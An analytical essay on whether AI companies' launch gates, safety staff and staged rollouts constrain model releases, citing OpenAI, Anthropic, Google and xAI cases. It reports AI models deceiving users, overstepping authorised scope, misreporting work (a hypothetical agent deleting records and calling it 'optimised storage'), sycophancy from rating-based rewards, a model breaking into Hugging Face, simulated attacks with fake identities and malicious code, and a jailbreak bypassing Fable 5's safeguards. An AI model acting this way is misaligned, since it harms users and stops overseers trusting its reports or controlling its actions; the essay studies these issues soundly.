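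These departures show that some well-informed people lost confidence in their employers, but not that the staff who remained had no influence. Disbanding a team can even increase its members' influence if they move into the groups that decide on launches. Coxon worked on training models, and his public complaint was about the whole race, so it isn't evidence of whether managers overruled a safety reviewer on any particular release.

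Resignation can attract a lot of attention. Axios counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's announcement within about a day. But the person who resigns gives up any say in the next decision. Anthropic's postponement came about two and a half months after the announcement, and the timing alone doesn't establish whether the publicity contributed to it.

### When customers reward caution

The main objection to this account is that caution can be profitable. If careless companies lose customers, managers will want oversight before release to protect their profits, and safety staff won't need a veto.

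To add this to the model, suppose that when only one company launches early, some customers notice and move 5 units of business to the careful one. The early launcher then earns 9 instead of 14, and the careful company earns 9 instead of 4. Each company now does better by testing whatever its rival does, because it earns 10 rather than 9 if the rival tests and 9 rather than 6 if the rival launches early. If customers move only 3 units, the early launcher earns 11, which is still more than the 10 it would earn by testing. The careful company earns 7, which is more than the 6 it would earn by also launching early, so the likely result is one company of each kind. Both companies will test only if customers move more than 4 units.

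There is some evidence that customers do have this effect. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies gave more support to work on explaining AI decisions once customers visibly wanted it. Practitioners also told Rakova and colleagues that reputational risk was the biggest incentive their leaders recognised. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it.

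Customers can reward testing only if they can tell which companies have done it, and before release they depend largely on what the company tells them. Concern for reputation also leads teams to prioritise some harms over others. Madaio and colleagues found that teams ranked problems partly by how bad they would look in a headline or whether they might go viral, which helps people who can attract attention. Deng and colleagues report a wider worry that arguments based on profit can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise.

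Anthropic's example counts against the objection. The company had built much of its public identity on safety, so it had an unusually large reputation to lose, yet it removed its promise to pause when it judged that competitors would not wait.

Business customers are probably the strongest objection to this case, because they can make demands before they sign a contract. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system until the supplier shows how well it works for different groups of patients. That could bring testing forward by months, but the hospital will ask mainly about the failures it expects to pay for, and its patients can't apply the same pressure because they aren't the ones buying the system.

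## Do AI companies' own launch gates stop launches?

A company's own launch gate could give someone the power that safety staff and outsiders lack before release, if that person can refuse a launch and sometimes does. A gate can stop a launch, as when OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results in safety tests. In the other cases discussed here, the companies launched with extra safeguards, hurried the tests, published the evidence late or bypassed the gate.

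### Who can say no at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model passes through the gate in six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. For each test, the company has decided in advance which score would suggest that the model has reached a dangerous threshold.
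2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
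4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information about it. The board can reverse it.

At OpenAI, only the chief executive and the board can stop a launch. The Safety Advisory Group can say no, but the chief executive can overrule it or decide without it. OpenAI states this explicitly so that the group has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so someone who opposes an important launch may wonder whether they will be reappointed. The board is better placed to refuse, but it first has to learn about the problem. In both the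 Challenger and Phoenix cases, the people at the top had not heard about the most serious problems.

OpenAI's arrangement is still better than the one for Phoenix, where nobody recorded a decision to go live. One identifiable person has to decide, and the company promises to document the group's recommendation and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying.

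The gate covers only "severe harm," however, which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles smaller harms elsewhere, and in 2025 it moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework. A habit of misleading users is therefore not enough to fail a model under these rules. It still matters indirectly, because the safeguards for a dangerous model may depend on the claim that the model follows instructions, and evidence of deception weakens that claim. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, also covers manipulation and loss of control. It rules out deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which OpenAI sets.

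The quality of the reports depends on the staff who write them, and outsiders can't easily check who they are. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the framework scores

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and sets warning thresholds below them. When a model reaches a warning threshold, staff write a response plan for internal councils to review. The company names several councils that might approve the plan, so who makes the final decision is less clear than at OpenAI.

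Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the launch decision using a capability report and a safeguards report. OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's. Requiring both people to agree makes approval a little harder, although the officer also works for the company.

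*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published rules of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Two researchers first scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

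Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table gives the results for the three companies described here. The "peer ceiling" is what a company would score if it copied, on each criterion, the best rule that any of the 12 companies had adopted.

| | Overall | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
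| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance, so companies could improve most there. Governance also requires the least new science, because companies can copy rules that a competitor already has.

Several of the weaknesses affect whether a gate can stop a launch. Most companies used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a launch. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company has never stated a maximum, its gatekeepers can't easily judge a model too risky to launch.

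The scores measure documents, as Stelling and colleagues stress. A company may be stricter in practice, or may ignore what it has published. It can also score well for having a threshold that is too high to catch anything. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and reasonable people could score some passages differently. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

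So a low score does not predict that a company will launch regardless. OpenAI had only 33% and withheld a model within a year.

### Launches that avoided or hurried the checks

The clearest bypass happened in late 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. The board had to approve the deployment of new models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and later confirmed it. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's directors learned that Microsoft had skipped the approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

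Microsoft never submitted the model for review, so a stricter test would not have helped. A launch gate works only if nobody can release a model to users without passing it, and Microsoft, a partner company, had both the model and a search engine to put it in.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff were invited to the launch party before the tests were done. A member of the company's preparedness team told the newspaper that the week was enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

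This resembles TSB's fixed date, with one important difference. TSB dropped a test that would probably have exposed its main fault. Nobody has shown that a longer test of GPT-4o would have led OpenAI to refuse the launch. The episode is good evidence that the date was putting pressure on the gate, and weak evidence that the gate reached the wrong answer. (OpenAI withdrew a later update to GPT-4o for flattering users, but that was a separate decision a year later.)

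In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had been given six months to test GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

That reply is reasonable for a test that a computer can repeat thousands of times, but much less convincing for exploratory work, in which a specialist tries something, thinks about the result and tries something else. If a specialist needs two months to find a capability, a one-week test will miss it no matter how many automated queries the company runs alongside.

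Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, the document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. During those weeks, people were using the model while nobody outside Google could examine the evidence for releasing it. Google may still have finished its safety work before the release. But a promise to publish such evidence has little influence on a launch if the company can fulfil it after the launch.

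xAI went further, on the evidence that Stelling and colleagues collected. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4's results in cybersecurity tests were above the thresholds in the draft. Like TSB lowering its target for internet banking, xAI removed a standard that its product would have failed. There may have been a good technical reason for the change, but anyone judging the launch by the final rules would not know there had been anything to fail.

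### Launches with added safeguards

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, is the best early example of a launch gate that changed a product. Anthropic could not rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It applied stricter safeguards even though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

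These measures included classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the servers holding the model's weights, which makes the weights harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need these measures. This difference suggests that the company's rules, and not just a general wish to improve security, determined which measures it added.

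The Challenger engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. Anthropic's rule reversed that burden of proof, so doubt about the model was a reason for more protection. OpenAI says it also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

Apollo Research, an outside group, also influenced the work on Opus 4. It tested an early version for deception and advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic kept training the model and reported that later versions behaved much better. Anthropic disclosed the advice in the system card, a longer document on a model's tests and safeguards.

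About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated attacks by some of the company's own staff. The change may have been sensible, since such attacks are very hard to prevent, but it also made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic needed to meet it. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a company explains its revisions, outsiders will struggle to tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment.

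OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. The company said then that it expected to update the framework before any model did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite only on 18 August 2026, after concluding that GPT-6 Astra might already have reached that level. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company paused some of its training.

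OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The model's system card is dated 3 September.

Constantin describes the added protection as monitoring that samples every token, the small units of text a model handles, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It increases the computing power required by about 20%. OpenAI had not been running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what that model could do. By 7 August, OpenAI was applying this monitoring whenever Astra was used with tools.

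OpenAI wouldn't have spent a fifth more on computing just to improve its documentation, so the capability rating, the break-in or both changed what it built. But it was revising its rules in the same weeks that it judged the model. That makes the rules a weak check, because a company that wants to launch can write a standard its model will meet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

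According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and whether it reported its work accurately.

Each of these faults makes the other worse. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its website. The agent deletes five years of customer records because the database is slow, then reports that it has "optimised storage". Someone could have restored the records from a backup that evening if the agent had reported the deletion, and the vague report would have done little harm if the agent had stayed within its task. OpenAI had built this model to handle complex tasks with less supervision, so users would have had fewer chances to notice either fault.

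Scrapping Astra 6.1 was costly for OpenAI. The decision came a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Sceptics could call the decision a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson expected that accusation, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes a stunt less likely.

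Which gate stopped the model is less clear. Deception and overstepping are not among the three capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks. Those behaviors could have undermined the case for the safeguards on a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills, or the company could have applied a separate standard for alignment. Neither Kanchwala nor Jackson mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes refuse a launch, but not that the group could have forced them to.

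On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In examples Jackson quotes from the report, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects.

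The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real life. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on alignment testing, was not reassured. He said the model's reasoning was uncertain and the model attacked even targets it had described as real.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI's gate failed when it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the same institute and by Apollo Research, so the company did have outside evidence. But the reported findings against GPT-6.1 only compare it with its predecessor. If the bar is "no worse than the last model", a new model can pass with the same faults as the last one. NASA's engineers similarly came to judge new O-ring damage against the damage on earlier flights. Unlike NASA's, the relative bar here did stop a decline, but to be reliable it also needs an absolute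 limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI said it would keep GPT-6.1's base model, build later versions of GPT-6 from it and work on the failings. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had withheld GPT-6.1. Several changes are public:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a form of deception it calls "blocker deception", and another on the model's internal deployment.
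- OpenAI tightened the model's cybersecurity safeguards and warned that they might get in the way of some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).
- The day before the release, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

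EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, so the model was not a less capable substitute.

None of these changes shows that OpenAI fixed the two faults. The launch came one day after the announcement, so the embedded assessors had very little time to affect it unless they had started earlier. The most direct evidence would be the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same two evaluations, but even a better score could mislead. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the underlying cause in place.

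Still, the decision changed which model people received and when they got a new one. Judged by whether a gate changed what a developer built or when the developer launched it, this is the strongest case for company gates.

### Whether the company should decide alone

Most critics accepted that OpenAI had made the right decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to decide. Jackson called it "negligent and naive" to rely on a private company to judge whether each new model is safe enough for the public. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and a competitor might use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies can release them.

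The academics at the Science Media Centre largely agreed. Barez welcomed the decision but asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to lead in setting enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

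The comparison with brakes is fair as a moral point, but it understates how hard the judgement is. Engineers know what brakes should do and can measure how often they fail, whereas people still disagree about how to measure deception in an AI agent and how much of it is too much. A government would face the same difficulty, perhaps with fewer specialists, but it would not lose customers by blocking a launch.

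OpenAI's stated position is closer to its critics' than one might expect. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. OpenAI also proposes that laboratories agree on limits to AI capability, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what a laboratory would have to do to pass it.

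The remaining disagreement is over whether an institution should only evaluate a model, which gives the company better evidence, or have the power to refuse its launch. The embedded assessors only evaluate. Their terms provide for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings, which should make it harder for the company to ignore bad news. The chief executive can still go ahead with the launch, though the published findings may be embarrassing.

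### A record of gate decisions

The known cases are a poor guide to how often launch gates work, because some kinds of cases are more likely to become public than others. Employees talk to journalists when a company rushes its tests. A company confirms that it has withheld a model when people were expecting it, and even then OpenAI did so only after a newspaper had the story. A model that staff spent three weeks fixing before launch, or that a company dropped before naming it, is unlikely to make the news. Missing these cases makes gates look weaker than they are. The public may also never hear that a chief executive overruled the safety advisers if nothing went wrong, and missing those cases would make gates look stronger than they are.

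Counting refusals would not solve the problem. Take two invented companies that have each brought 20 models to the gate and withheld one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as first submitted | 7 | 19 |
| Approved after changes to the model or its safeguards | 12 | 0 |
| Withheld | 1 | 1 |
| Approved against the advisers' recommendation (included above) | 0 | 6 |

The two companies' gates look the same from outside, but Company A's affected 13 of its 20 models and Company B's affected only one. Company B approved the other 19 without changes. The six overruled objections in the last row make it hard to believe that this was because its teams, knowing the gate was strict, had prepared so thoroughly that the gatekeepers had nothing to correct.

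A useful record would cover every model that reached the gate, including those the company never announced. For each model, it would give the launch date planned before testing began, how long testers had, the thresholds in place before anyone saw the results, and any later changes to them. It would also give the advisers' recommendation, the final decision, who made it, what staff changed as a result, and the actual launch date. Problems found after release would show whether the gate's tests had covered the right things.

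An auditor with such a record could calculate how often advisers objected, how often leaders overruled them, and whether models launched over an objection did worse. A company may release only a handful of major models a year, so the auditor would need several years of decisions or records from several companies. Companies can fairly object to publishing test details that would help attackers or competitors, but they could still show those details to the auditor and publish yearly totals. OpenAI has already promised to document its advisers' recommendations and reasoning, so it should have much of this record.

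## Do staged rollouts catch harm while it is small?

People deciding whether to launch an AI system have to rely on tests, but some faults appear only in use. A staged rollout is meant to reveal these faults before they reach everyone. Something similar happened inside OpenAI in 2026, when the company suspended a long-running model after staff saw it fail in new ways. The evidence from releases to outside users is weaker. In the three discussed here, no early stage caught a harm before the company widened access, although one gave the company time to build better safeguards.

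### How a staged rollout works

A hypothetical company with 10 million users gives a new version of its chatbot to 1% of them for a week, to 10% for a second week, and then to everyone. During the first two weeks, the remaining users keep the old version so the company can compare the two. Serious complaints normally run at 20 a week per 100,000 users, and the company decides beforehand to halt the rollout if the new version's rate exceeds 40. To reverse the rollout, engineers send everyone's requests back to the old version, which they have kept running.

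Suppose the new version raises complaints to 60 per 100,000. The first stage has 100,000 users, so about 60 people complain before the company halts. If the company had released it to everyone at once, about 6,000 would have complained in the same week.

A first stage can also be too small. With 1,000 users, the company would expect 0.6 complaints in the week and would see none about 55% of the time. The stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm and small enough to keep it tolerable, which is impossible if a single occurrence would be a catastrophe.

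The method also depends on the harm appearing quickly. If people start complaining three weeks after they get the new version, the first complaints arrive on day 22, a week after everyone has it. A chatbot that slowly made people emotionally dependent would pass every stage. The company could recognise a slow harm by keeping a small group on the old version for several months for comparison, but not while the harm was still small.

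The company needs a measure that gets worse when the harm occurs. Complaints will reveal a chatbot that insults its users, but they are much less useful if users enjoy what is hurting them, or if the victim is someone else, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with the chatbot's help.

It should also set the halt rule in advance and make it hard to waive, because a manager who can waive a rule may do so repeatedly, as NASA's booster manager did before the Challenger disaster.

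Finally, the company must be able to withdraw the system, which rules out publishing the model's weights. Even a plan to publish them later carries the risk of an early leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days.

These conditions apply to a rollout meant to detect harm. A company may instead stage a rollout to delay harm, which works only until someone else releases something equivalent. Or it may want to give outsiders time to prepare, which works only if they know what is coming and have the means to respond.

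### GPT-2 and the value of delay

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It published the rest over the next nine months. The table shows each version's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and how credible people found its writing in a survey by researchers at Cornell University.

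| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Each stage of GPT-2's release made a larger model available to everyone. Companies now more often release one model to successively larger groups. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2.

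OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research. Besides the Cornell survey, a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI staff built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, and they monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report that the staff found people discussing misuse but nobody who seemed able to carry out a serious attack. They admit that governments and other skilled groups were much harder to observe.

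It is unclear what finding would have stopped the next stage. OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's results or malicious use of the third version could change its plan to publish the fourth, but it gave no threshold for either. It had said that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, yet in November it published the largest model with a detector that fell well short of that standard. OpenAI said the small rise in the credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, had made it more inclined to publish.

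Withholding GPT-2 was achieving little by the time OpenAI released the full model in November. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

The feared wave of misuse did not appear during those nine months. When OpenAI published the last version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compared the decision to financial trading, in which someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. That seems a fair verdict on GPT-2. MIT Technology Review reported that some critics called the delay a publicity stunt. The research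 OpenAI did during the delay counts against that charge, but it found no harm that the delay had prevented.

OpenAI learned more about real misuse from its next model, GPT-3, which it kept on its own servers and first offered to a small group. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but people also used GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. To make disinformation harder to produce, OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers, but a pilot with a few customers showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. An early stage can reveal this kind of problem, and OpenAI found it only because it could see how people used the model.

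### GPT-4o and the wrong measure

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first and could withdraw it at any time, but it still released the update to everyone with this serious fault.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company compared ratings and usage between users who got the new version and users who kept the old one, and users seemed to like the update. Some of the experienced staff who tried the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave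 the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because users' approval was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes made the model more agreeable. It then used the same kind of rating to help judge the result. A model that flatters people is likely to score well in both training and testing, so testing it on ten times as many users might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

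The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored it over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore caught the fault within days, but only after it had finished the rollout. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI kept the harm short by reversing the update, but releasing it in stages did little to limit how many people were exposed. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users for the weekend, it might have received the same warnings with a twentieth of the exposure. It might also have missed them, since a small group had already tried the update and seemed satisfied.

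Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, sometimes add a trial with volunteers, and announce even minor updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It may have applied this standard when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If so, a failed rollout helped make a later pre-launch check stricter. But OpenAI did not promise a minimum length for each stage or name a result that would automatically halt a rollout.

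### Claude Mythos Preview and time to prepare

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 mainly to give others time to prepare. The model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploited them, with almost no human help. Criminals could have used it to do a lot of damage.

Anthropic's staff were the first users. They got an early version on 24 February, after Anthropic had spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, the first time it had done so before widespread internal use. On 7 April Anthropic announced that the users would include 11 outside organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own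 systems and in open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

Anthropic states in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. The company chose the restriction and could end it at any time.

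Unauthorized users may also have got around the restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems.

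Large software companies made good use of the time. Within about a month of the announcement, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, could not keep up. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects and they had fixed 75 (14%). Some asked the company to slow down. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check each one and write a fix, so their speed would have limited how much a longer delay could help.

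The proportion fixed was no higher in the autumn. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) stated that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. These figures cover flaws of every severity found by any Claude model, so they are not directly comparable with those from May. Some of the flaws had also been reported recently, leaving less time to fix them.

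Outsiders have questioned the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger and found 421 fixes in one and 202 in the other. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about security flaws, but anyone can check these discrepancies, and he accepts that AI is valuable for finding flaws.

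Anthropic used the same interval to build safeguards for a public version. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous model, and ITPro reports that it tested new safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. On 9 June, it decided that its safeguards were robust enough and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

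Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic supported its decision by citing a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

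The restriction changed what Anthropic built and when the public got it. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. But it judged whether the safeguards were adequate without having said in advance how much resistance to attack would be enough.

Anthropic also didn't wait for the repairs before releasing Fable 5. Software developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, but Fable 5 came out 63 days after the April announcement. The flaws matter less if safeguards stop the public from using Fable 5 to exploit them, but Anthropic itself had warned that others would soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview, perhaps without such safeguards.

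Anthropic had to withdraw both models on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls in response to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass exposed no special danger because weaker models could find the same flaws. The company added a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and restored public access on 1 July. A hosted model can evidently be withdrawn from everyone at short notice, but a government order prompted this withdrawal, not Anthropic's own monitoring.

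Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw the release as a repeat of GPT-2, in which a company calls a model too dangerous to release and then releases it anyway. The two releases differ in an important way, though, because OpenAI published GPT-2 in a form it could neither monitor nor recall. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little about the weaknesses that make cyberattacks dangerous. The slow repair of open-source software supports the second point, and suggests that next time a company should arrange help for the people doing the repairs before sending them thousands of reports.

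### Publishing the halt rule and the results

In all three cases, the companies' accounts don't specify a measurable result that would have halted the rollout. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a company continued because the evidence was good or because it wanted to continue.

Suppose the invented chatbot company published the following record of another update. It had again promised to halt if serious complaints rose above 40 a week per 100,000 users.

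| Week | Users with the update | Complaints per 100,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 36 | Continue |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 47 | Continue |
| 3 | 10,000,000 | 48 | Reverse |

The company broke its rule at the end of the second week. In the third week, about 4,800 people made serious complaints, compared with 2,000 in a normal week. The first stage also seems to have been too small to be reliable, because it produced only 36 complaints, and a difference of a few could easily have been chance.

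OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is frank, but it does not say how many people were in the A/B test, how long the test lasted, or how many of the expert testers had doubts. Those figures would help show whether a longer test could have caught the fault or whether OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. For Mythos Preview, a useful rule would have stated how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to survive, and what share of the serious flaws had to be fixed, before Anthropic widened access. Anthropic did publish running totals, which is why Garrity could find the discrepancies.

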